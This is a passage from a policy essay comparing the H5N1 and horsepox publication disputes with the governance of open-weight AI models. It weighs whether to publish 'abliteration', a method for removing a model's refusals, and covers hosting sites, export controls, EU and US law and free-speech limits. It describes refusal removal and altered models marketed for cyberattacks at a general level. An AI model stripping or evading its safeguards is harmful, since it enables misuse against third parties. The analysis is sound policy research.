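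Meanwhile the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the details outside the European Union. He first said he was prepared to publish without one (Scudellari, *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?*), but then applied under protest. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) puts the possible penalty for refusing at six years in prison and $102,000 in fines. The government granted the licence in April 2012, but Erasmus still went to court to contest the requirement. It lost in 2013. In mid-2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling because Fouchier had already applied for and received the licence, so the case left open whether a government may require a licence to publish science.

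All of these reviews came very late. When the board first met over the papers, the altered viruses already existed and Fouchier had announced his. In 2007, the board had proposed a system for overseeing such research at an earlier stage, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that the board was still waiting for an official response when the dispute broke out.

### Horsepox and the rules on funding

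In January 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported in the journal *PLOS ONE* that they had built a live horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not a serious danger to people and may be extinct in nature, but it is related to smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. The researchers wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics objected that the paper would help anyone trying to recreate smallpox, and defenders replied that biologists had long known this was possible. The journal's committee on misuse cleared the paper more than a year after the team had made the virus.

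In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) had already distinguished several ways in which true information can do harm. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or from proof that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards a danger that is already public. Bostrom noted that the smallpox genome was already public. The horsepox paper added a demonstration on a related virus, and the controversy added attention.

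Since the bird flu dispute, the US government has moved its main check from publication to funding. The table lists the main measures. Epstein reviews those up to 2024. The last is a policy the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July.

| Date | Measure | Effect on federally funded research |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on research open to misuse | Extra review for work that combined any of 15 pathogens or toxins with any of seven kinds of experimental result |
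| February 2013 | H5N1 framework | Review above the level of the funding agency, with seven mandatory criteria |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | No money for work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals |
| December 2017 | Health department framework | Ended the pause for that department and required review of work expected to create a likely pandemic pathogen |
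| May 2024 | Combined policy | Review of a wider range of experiments |
| May 2025 | Executive order | Suspended work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research |
| July 2026 | Replacement policy | No money for seven kinds of dangerous result, and independent review of borderline projects |

Accidents prompted the 2014 pause. Federal laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. None of these accidents involved a deliberately enhanced pathogen, but they showed that even the best-equipped laboratories make mistakes.

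Epstein counts only four projects that went through the 2017 framework's review in seven years. The department approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of another, and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 said their institutions did work that might create the kind of pathogen the framework covers. Epstein concludes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or the framework missed most of the research it was meant to cover.

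The 2026 policy may have the opposite problem. It covers any pathogen whose alteration could have "significant negative societal consequences", which leaves much to judgement. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks it could prove anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive in practice (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects stay on hold until agencies issue guidance and set up the independent review board. The board was due by 18 October and guidance to institutions by 17 November, and both dates seem to have passed without a public announcement.

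### Publishing a way to remove refusals

Publishing research helps attackers more in some fields and defenders more in others. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed judging the balance by whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether a remedy exists, and how easily that remedy spreads. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more, because a company can often write a repair within weeks and send it to every user. Publishing how to make a new virus may not, since some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against.

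Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed too much from computer security. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which nobody can update like software. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They didn't consider the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion alone doesn't justify secrecy.

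Arditi and colleagues' paper on the refusal direction is in some ways easier to misuse than the bird flu papers. Using Fouchier's results required a secure laboratory and practical skill that comes only from years at the bench, while using the refusal paper required only some programming and a copy of a model. Free tools later made the programming unnecessary, and they spread worldwide at almost no cost.

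The worst case from removing a model's refusals is much less serious than the worst case from gain-of-function research. An enhanced flu virus could start a pandemic by itself, while the harm from an altered model is limited by its capabilities, which were probably modest in 2024.

The ordinary benefits of both kinds of paper go mainly to specialists. Flu researchers hoped to recognise dangerous mutations in wild birds, and AI researchers learned how a model decides to refuse, which may help them reduce refusals of harmless requests.

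#### Was it right to publish the 2024 finding?

A common defence of publication is that somebody else would soon have found the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this if the other person is a researcher who would also publish, because every member of a field could use the same excuse. They want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should make. The defence works if the attackers would have found the method themselves. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's similar results suggest that other leading virologists could have done the work, but are little evidence about whether terrorists could have.

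This defence is stronger for refusals. Attackers could already remove them by fine-tuning a model, as Arditi and colleagues argued, so most people with the skill to follow the paper had another way to get what they wanted. Kapoor and colleagues' later framework for marginal risk goes further than Shevlane and Dafoe would, because it counts what is already available, regardless of who published it. This describes a single paper's effect more fairly, though small effects can add up here too.

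Publication also helped people trying to make models safer. Kuo and colleagues, for example, used abliteration to test other researchers' defences. If Arditi and colleagues had not published, some developers might have kept relying on refusals while attackers quietly removed them.

On the other hand, publication warned defenders but gave them no way to fix the problem. Developers could not update copies that people had already downloaded, and two years later even a defence designed against abliteration usually failed to stop it. Shevlane and Dafoe would expect publication to favour attackers in a case like this. Publication also drew attention to the method, and the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face has since grown about tenfold.

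Telling developers privately about refusal removal before publishing, as is customary with software flaws, would probably have achieved little, because there was no fix for anyone to write in the meantime. A delay would have been useful only for persuading developers to reconsider planned releases.

A more practical compromise was to publish the finding without working code. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that insight, code and trained weights help different people. Those who gain most from any of them are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people want to remove a model's refusals and ten could work out how to do it alone. A paper might enable another 90, and a free tool the remaining 900. The tool would then add ten times as many users as the paper, but developers would learn little about refusals from it that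 they hadn't learned from the paper.

On balance, publishing the finding seems justified. Developers needed its main lesson, that refusals are a poor reason to consider a release safe, and the people it helped most directly could mostly have used fine-tuning instead. The case for releasing ready-made code is weaker. Code lets other researchers check the result and test defences, but they could do much of this if the code were shared on request. But withholding it would have caused only a limited delay, since the method was simple enough for others to write their own tools.

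The same reasoning could give a different answer for another discovery, such as a cheap way to restore hazardous biology knowledge to a strong model whose developer had filtered it out of the training data. Few attackers would find such a method themselves, the possible harm would be extreme, and there might be no other cheap route to the same result. A researcher who found it should probably tell developers and governments that the filter fails, so that they stop relying on it, but keep the method secret. Even then, secrecy has risks. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can make it more attractive, and that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

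### Why weights are more like the virus

The bird flu dispute ended with both papers in print, but the journals published only descriptions of the work, and the altered viruses stayed in secure laboratories. The Federal Select Agent Program also restricts who may hold the most dangerous pathogens in the United States, and the 2026 policy leaves it in place. Supporters of open weights might cite the dispute as a precedent, but the method was published in full while the material stayed under strict control.

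Weights resemble a virus sample because the difficult work is already done. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that published weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model. The Brown University students who replicated GPT-2 from the published research had to train their own version, whereas anyone who downloaded OpenAI's weights did not. No one can recall weights or a virus after release, and people can copy weights faster than any laboratory can grow and ship a virus.

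The resemblance is closer for some harms than for others. In a cyberattack, a capable model can carry out most of the steps, so distributing its weights comes close to distributing the weapon. The resemblance is much weaker in biology, because someone with a model still has to produce a pathogen. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with models completed the core tasks no more often than novices without them. An enhanced virus that escapes, by contrast, spreads from person to person without further human effort.

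The possible defences differ too. There may be no vaccine against a new virus, but if a model can find software flaws, defenders can use it to repair some of them before the model is released, as with GLM-5.3. Repairing software does nothing against scams, and Shevlane and Dafoe's point about social habits applies to those.

The largest difference between dangerous pathogens and open models is how many people have a use for them. Only a few specialist laboratories can use a more contagious strain of H5N1, so almost nothing is lost by keeping it from everyone else. Hospitals, companies and students all use open models, so treating every model like a dangerous pathogen would sacrifice far more than biosecurity rules do. Those rules also leave harmless microbes such as baker's yeast unrestricted. The closer analogy is therefore a rule that leaves most models alone and restricts the few that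 could cause extreme harm without their refusals, provided that someone can identify them.

The board's first plan, to give full details only to authorised researchers, resembles vetted access to a model. It never took effect, so we can't learn from it whether such access works. AI developers have an advantage over journal editors because they can let researchers use a model on the developer's server without giving them a copy, whereas researchers have to read a paper to use it.

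### The case for reviewing early

The bird flu and horsepox disputes both suggest that a review at publication comes too late to do much good. By then the virus exists, scientists have spent years on it, and reviewers can choose only how much to print. Before the work starts, reviewers can choose a safer experiment or decline to fund a dangerous one. Kimi K3 was in a similar position in July 2026, when government testers examined a finished model whose release date Moonshot had already announced. An early review of an open-weight model would come before pre-training, while the developer can still leave hazardous material out of the data, and before the developer promises the weights to anyone.

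Some biologists objected to early review, arguing that nobody can know an experiment's result beforehand. Epstein answers that a rule cannot require people to finish an experiment to learn whether they should have done it. He is right, but surprises still happen, as Z.ai found with GLM-5.3's hacking ability, so early review also needs later checks. The 2026 policy requires scientists to keep reassessing their work, to stop if it may have crossed into the banned category, and to report this within 24 hours. A developer could similarly test a model several times during training and pause if its abilities pass a limit set in advance.

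Early review also depends on who decides which projects need it. Under the 2017 framework, reviewers could examine only projects that somebody had flagged, and few people flagged any. Under the 2026 policy, the new board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations by scientists that their work is not a concern. AI developers that classify their own models have the same incentive to find nothing worrying, so it would be worth having outsiders audit their low-risk classifications too.

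The wording of a rule matters just as much. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the National Institutes of Health had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the agency's infectious disease institute, denied it. Epstein traces their disagreement to a definition: Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only work that required special review. A law on "dangerous" open models would lead to the same kind of dispute unless it specified which tests and scores make a model dangerous.

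The claim that full publication proved safe has less support. Even if nobody has misused the bird flu papers, that is weak evidence about a rare catastrophe. If the papers had created a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year, 14 years without one would still have been about 98.6 percent likely. The board's reversal also does not prove that its first decision was wrong, since the board had revised papers and additional data the second time.

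The American system is also a poor model for deciding who the rules should cover. All the measures in the table work mainly through federal funding. A private American company, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, paid for the horsepox research, and Evans's team did it in Canada, so even the 2026 ban on funding the re-creation of extinct pathogens would not have stopped it. Epstein notes that covering privately funded research would take new legislation, or new regulations under existing law. The companies behind the strongest open models don't depend on research grants, so conditions on grants would give the government almost no influence over them.

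## Who could enforce limits on open weights

A government could apply limits on open weights at five points. The table lists each point and what a rule there could still stop once copies of a model are circulating.

| Who the rule binds | What it could still stop once copies exist |
|---|---|
| The developer | Only the release of later models |
| Sites that host downloads | Easy public access to the original and to altered copies |
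| Companies that run models for customers | Use by people who lack the hardware |
| Businesses that use models | Use by companies that obey the law |
| Individuals | Very little, because the model runs on a private machine |

When refusals are easy to remove, a rule that bans altered copies of a model but allows the original is harder to enforce. If an altered copy of a small model is deleted, anyone with the original and a free tool can make another in minutes. The rules that can be enforced are therefore mainly those on the first release and on large-scale hosting.

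### What the law asks of developers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly exempts open models. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation the Act otherwise requires, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

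A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights used for each word fragment, times the number of fragments in the training data. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights on about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the limit. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights for each fragment and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the limit, although V3 was at least as capable as the Llama model on most tests. The European Commission can also designate models below the limit, but someone has to notice them first.

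Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining these developers in August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but with open weights the developer could delete only its own copy. These rules mostly don't cover people who remove refusals. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the change used more than a third of the original training computation, and abliteration uses a tiny fraction of that.

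The United States relies on a review that is officially voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, led to a framework that the administration completed in August but did not publish. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers among the things outsiders didn't know. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models for review, and that the framework disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Taken literally, that leaves room for a review before release, but outsiders can't tell without the text whether officials expect one.

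Companies have a reason to cooperate anyway. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the review as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The June order against Anthropic was such a control, and it required a licence for use by any foreign person, even inside the United States (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). *The crypto wars are back*, by the security company Corgea, reports that the government lifted the controls after three weeks, though access to one of the models remained limited.

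A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026) warns that if the department now treats models as controlled technology, the precedent could affect far more than one or two developers.

Export controls would be harder to use on open weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that a January 2025 rule restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights but exempted published ones. *The open weight paradox*, a forum post, quotes the Commerce Department's reasoning that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the exemption rested on an older principle of American export law,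 which leaves published technology uncontrolled. To stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, the government would probably have to impose a licence requirement before the release. It would therefore have to know about the danger in advance, and a voluntary review of closed models does little to ensure that.

Some states have considered stronger rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* cited as a proposal to limit the distribution of open models. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a modified version of it, would help cause mass casualties or comparable damage. Because it covered modified versions, the bill came close to judging a model without its refusals. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

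California's later law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and must report serious safety incidents, but the law doesn't stop them from releasing a model. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's draft for Congress used the same figures as a threshold for blocking a model. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

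### What hosting sites remove

Hosting sites can delete altered copies, and Hugging Face's content policy seems to require it in some cases. The policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in early October the site removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive hacking. In November the same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Other uploaders were openly marketing models for cyberattacks. The creators of one such model said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Thousands of other models without refusals remained on the site. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed the first model and not the others.

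The company may be trying to distinguish models made for attacks from models that only answer everything. The policy's wording supports this, since removing refusals doesn't prove that someone designed the model for crime. But several models advertised for attacks stayed up, so the company apparently doesn't apply that test consistently either. The test is also easy to avoid, because an uploader can change a model's title without changing its weights.

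A ban on all altered copies would be clearer but would also cover legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the site's free distribution of these models was "not altogether helpful". According to 何 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, he also grants that security professionals can use them to investigate weaknesses. Andrew Arditi, who led the 2024 research on the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". 何 reports that Arditi wants a middle path between models that only their developers control and models with nearly every limit removed.

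Hugging Face's record with image models also suggests that it moderates lightly. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's finding that seven of the site's nine top image tools would undress a woman when plainly asked. Stricter moderation would probably do more to prevent this kind of abuse than to prevent harm from organised hackers, who depend less on ready-made tools.

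Deleting altered copies of small language models would be only a minor obstacle for people who want them. The obstacle would be larger for GLM-5.3, which costs more to alter, but only until someone shared a copy elsewhere. GLM-5.2, at 1.51 terabytes, would take about a day and a half to download over a 100-megabit connection, so file size wouldn't prevent people from sharing such models privately, as they did with LLaMA.

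Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could make the platform's policy stricter or looser. Nvidia has more to lose from a scandal than a small company does, but it also sells more chips when more people run open models.

### Companies that run models and companies that use them

Most people who want to use the largest models need a company to run them, and that company knows which model it is offering. A government could forbid it to serve a model that failed a safety test, or require it to check customers and monitor use. American authorities could easily enforce such rules against the Palo Alto startup that sells a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls that don't work, but it also says that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse.

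Companies that only rent out chips are harder to regulate. They may not know what their customers are running, and inspecting it would take away the privacy that hospitals and banks want from open models. They can check who their customers are, but a careful criminal could pose as an ordinary business. Renting the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends as a minimum for Kimi K3 would cost about $128 an hour, at $2 per chip, which is probably too small an order to attract attention.

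Rules for business users do the least against misuse. Amodei made this point when he opposed barring American companies from Chinese models. Yet most of the measures that American officials have considered against those models would work mainly by discouraging businesses. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* lists four that officials discussed in 2025:

- adding Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of restricted foreign organisations
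- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- issuing a security advisory to discourage use of the models
- using the department's powers over supply chains to restrict them

Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation blocked all four. Kimi K3 revived interest in July 2026. Axios' sources also described procurement rules and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. In August Axios called the question "far from resolved". American trade groups were still lobbying to preserve access in December, which suggests the question remained open.

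Z.ai's case suggests that the first measure, adding more developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, would not effectively cut off American access to their models unless officials enforced the list much more broadly. One of Axios' sources expected that it would. The department listed Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025, but the list mainly restricts what others may supply to a company and doesn't directly forbid people to download what it has published. Z.ai went on to release GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face, an American company, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in it had suffered.

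These measures also address a different danger. A guarantee against breaches protects the company that uses a model rather than the victims of a criminal who uses it, and none of the four measures would apply to an American model without refusals.

Rules on businesses could still influence developers indirectly. MacCarthy wants the United States to make compliance with its safety rules a condition of market access for every model, open or closed. A Chinese developer that wanted American customers would then have a reason to submit to tests before release. The condition would have more influence on companies that earn money from hosted services abroad than on those that publish weights mainly for prestige or influence.

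Limits are hardest to enforce against individuals. Laws against fraud and murder already cover what they might do with a model, and the police can't see what runs on a private computer. A narrow ban on possession can still be useful once the police have seized the computer. In 2025 the British government proposed such a ban for AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. A ban on every model without refusals would be much broader, and would criminalize researchers who study these models unless it exempted them.

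### What Beijing might do

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the Chinese government could restrict the supply more effectively than any other government. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

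In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping said that China must "encourage open source and openness", which some commentators took as a commitment to open weights. Webster points out that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and for better safeguards against losing control of it. A Chinese regulation on generative AI similarly gives equal emphasis to development and security. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

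The Chinese government has good reasons to keep allowing releases. Open models spread Chinese technology abroad, may bring business to Chinese cloud companies, and put pressure on American rivals' prices. They also help developers that can't get enough chips to serve all their customers. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this. The government already monitors the platforms dissidents would have to use to reach people, and the best models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger for restrictions. If he is right, a serious attack on a target in China using an altered Chinese model could do more to end open releases than anything the US government does.

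Several observers expected a change during 2026. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported policy analysts' warnings that new rules might be imminent. Around the same time, China was reported to be considering limits on exporting its best models. *Open or closed AI?* (Jaipragas, 2026) said both governments had indicated they "would not think twice" about shutting other countries out. In October, *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) said China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

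So far the visible changes have come from companies. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, and DeepSeek now requires a separate approval before publishing weights. Both companies may have acted partly to avoid a government limit. An export limit would differ from a safety rule because it could keep strong models inside China without requiring anyone to test them, and Chinese criminals might still have access.

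### Whether a leaky ban is worth having

The most common objection to a national ban is that it would restrain only those who obey it. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a US ban would bind legitimate companies while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

MacCarthy replies that governments ban many things that determined people can still get. MacCarthy cites gun laws, among other examples, but weights are easier to copy than guns. Copyright infringement is a better comparison, because it also involves files anyone can copy. The law hasn't eliminated piracy, but it keeps pirated films off the main commercial services, and many people don't bother to look further. MacCarthy expects a ban on dangerous open models to drive them underground in the same way, because attackers need somewhere to download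 the weights and somewhere to run them, and American law can reach the largest companies that provide either.

This overstates how much attackers depend on those companies. People can share weights directly, and small models run on laptops. MacCarthy acknowledges that American law can't easily reach foreign facilities, and proposes cooperation with China on narrow technical dangers. But the basic point is sound. If a free ten-minute tool increases misuse because some people wouldn't make more effort, then rules that restore some of that effort should deter some of them.

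A ban would be easiest to enforce on the largest models, where it would deter the fewest people. Impulsive misusers mostly depend on small models, and millions of copies of those are already beyond control. The organised groups most likely to misuse the largest models can rent chips abroad or under a false name. A ban on hosting would still raise those groups' costs and leave more records for investigators. It would do more against loosely organised criminals who want a ready-made service than against a foreign intelligence agency.

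Corgea compares the dispute with the American controls on encryption in the 1990s, which failed as strong encryption spread worldwide. The comparison is a fair warning about national rules on software that foreigners can also write. But the strongest models need expensive hardware, unlike encryption programs, which ran on any computer. Strong encryption also benefits everyone who banks online, far more people than need an altered model that can write ransomware.

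A ban's timing matters more than how many copies it eventually removes. A binding rule on a developer prevents every copy of a model that has never been public, but only some use of one released a week earlier. Foreign competitors limit the effect of even a ban imposed before release. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 openly the day after the June order against Anthropic. The order could not keep foreigners from using a Chinese model that was nearly as good.

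### Whether publishing weights is speech

In the United States, a rule against publishing weights may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Critics of SB 1047 argued that weights are like computer code and that courts have treated code as speech. They relied on lawsuits that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein and others brought against the encryption controls in the 1990s. In 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed with Bernstein that source code could be protected expression, but the court later withdrew the opinion, and the government relaxed the controls before a final ruling.

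In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. This seems right about a typical download, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. It is less clearly right about research such as that of Arditi and colleagues, which other researchers can check only if they have the same weights. A court could protect the sharing of weights among researchers without protecting every release.

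Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that removed copy protection from DVDs. The court accepted that the code was speech but found that the order was aimed at the program's function. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* was written by people who disagree about whether SB 1047 was good policy but all consider the free-speech objection to it weak. The DVD case also shows that such an order can be hard to enforce, because copies of the program continued to circulate.

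A licensing system would face a harder legal test than a ban on specific conduct, because American courts are especially suspicious of requirements to get permission before speaking. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and courts to review their decisions promptly. A similar system for weights would need published criteria and firm deadlines. The 2026 framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't find either in it.

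The burden of proof is the biggest problem for the stricter proposals. Özcan and colleagues would require the developer to show that a release is safe. If courts applied the film-censorship standard, the government would have to show that the release is dangerous, so poor tests would favour release. A duty to test and report results avoids this problem but might raise another. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may themselves violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test case.

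### Countries that build on other people's weights

Limits set in Washington or Beijing would also affect countries that had no say in them. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), raises this as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run AI without depending on a foreign government or company. Earlier that year, CNAS (2026) found that countries increasingly saw open weights as the most practical way to avoid being tied to one supplier.

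National AI projects already depend heavily on foreign open-weight models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the think tank's index of such projects, counts 139 of them in 56 jurisdictions. CNAS (2026) reports that most of the national model projects that disclose their starting point are fine-tuned versions of foreign open-weight models, and that three fifths of those foreign models are American. Meta's Llama is the most common. Projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have used models from the French company Mistral.

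These countries can keep the weights they already have, but they would fall behind if new releases stopped. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that closing American open models would steer the world towards Chinese ones. That is a serious drawback of a rule that binds only American developers, and such a rule would add little safety if the Chinese models were equally easy to misuse.

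Open weights don't guarantee independence either. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's approach with Huawei's earlier expansion in telecommunications, saying that Chinese companies give away the weights, sell the products around them and profit from the dependence. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns Europeans that uncritical use of Chinese models would replace one dependence with another. A country that needs foreign chips, cloud services and new versions remains exposed even if nobody can take back its current model.

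The sovereignty objection is stronger against a broad ban than against a narrow capability threshold. A model that answers citizens' questions in Danish or Bulgarian doesn't need to be the best in the world at finding software flaws. But governments also want strong models for their own cyber defence, and a threshold would withhold those first. Vetted access on an American server would let governments use these models, but they would still depend on Washington, which could cut them off as abruptly as it did in June. Allied governments would have more reason to accept a threshold if they helped set it and were guaranteed continued access to the models it withheld.
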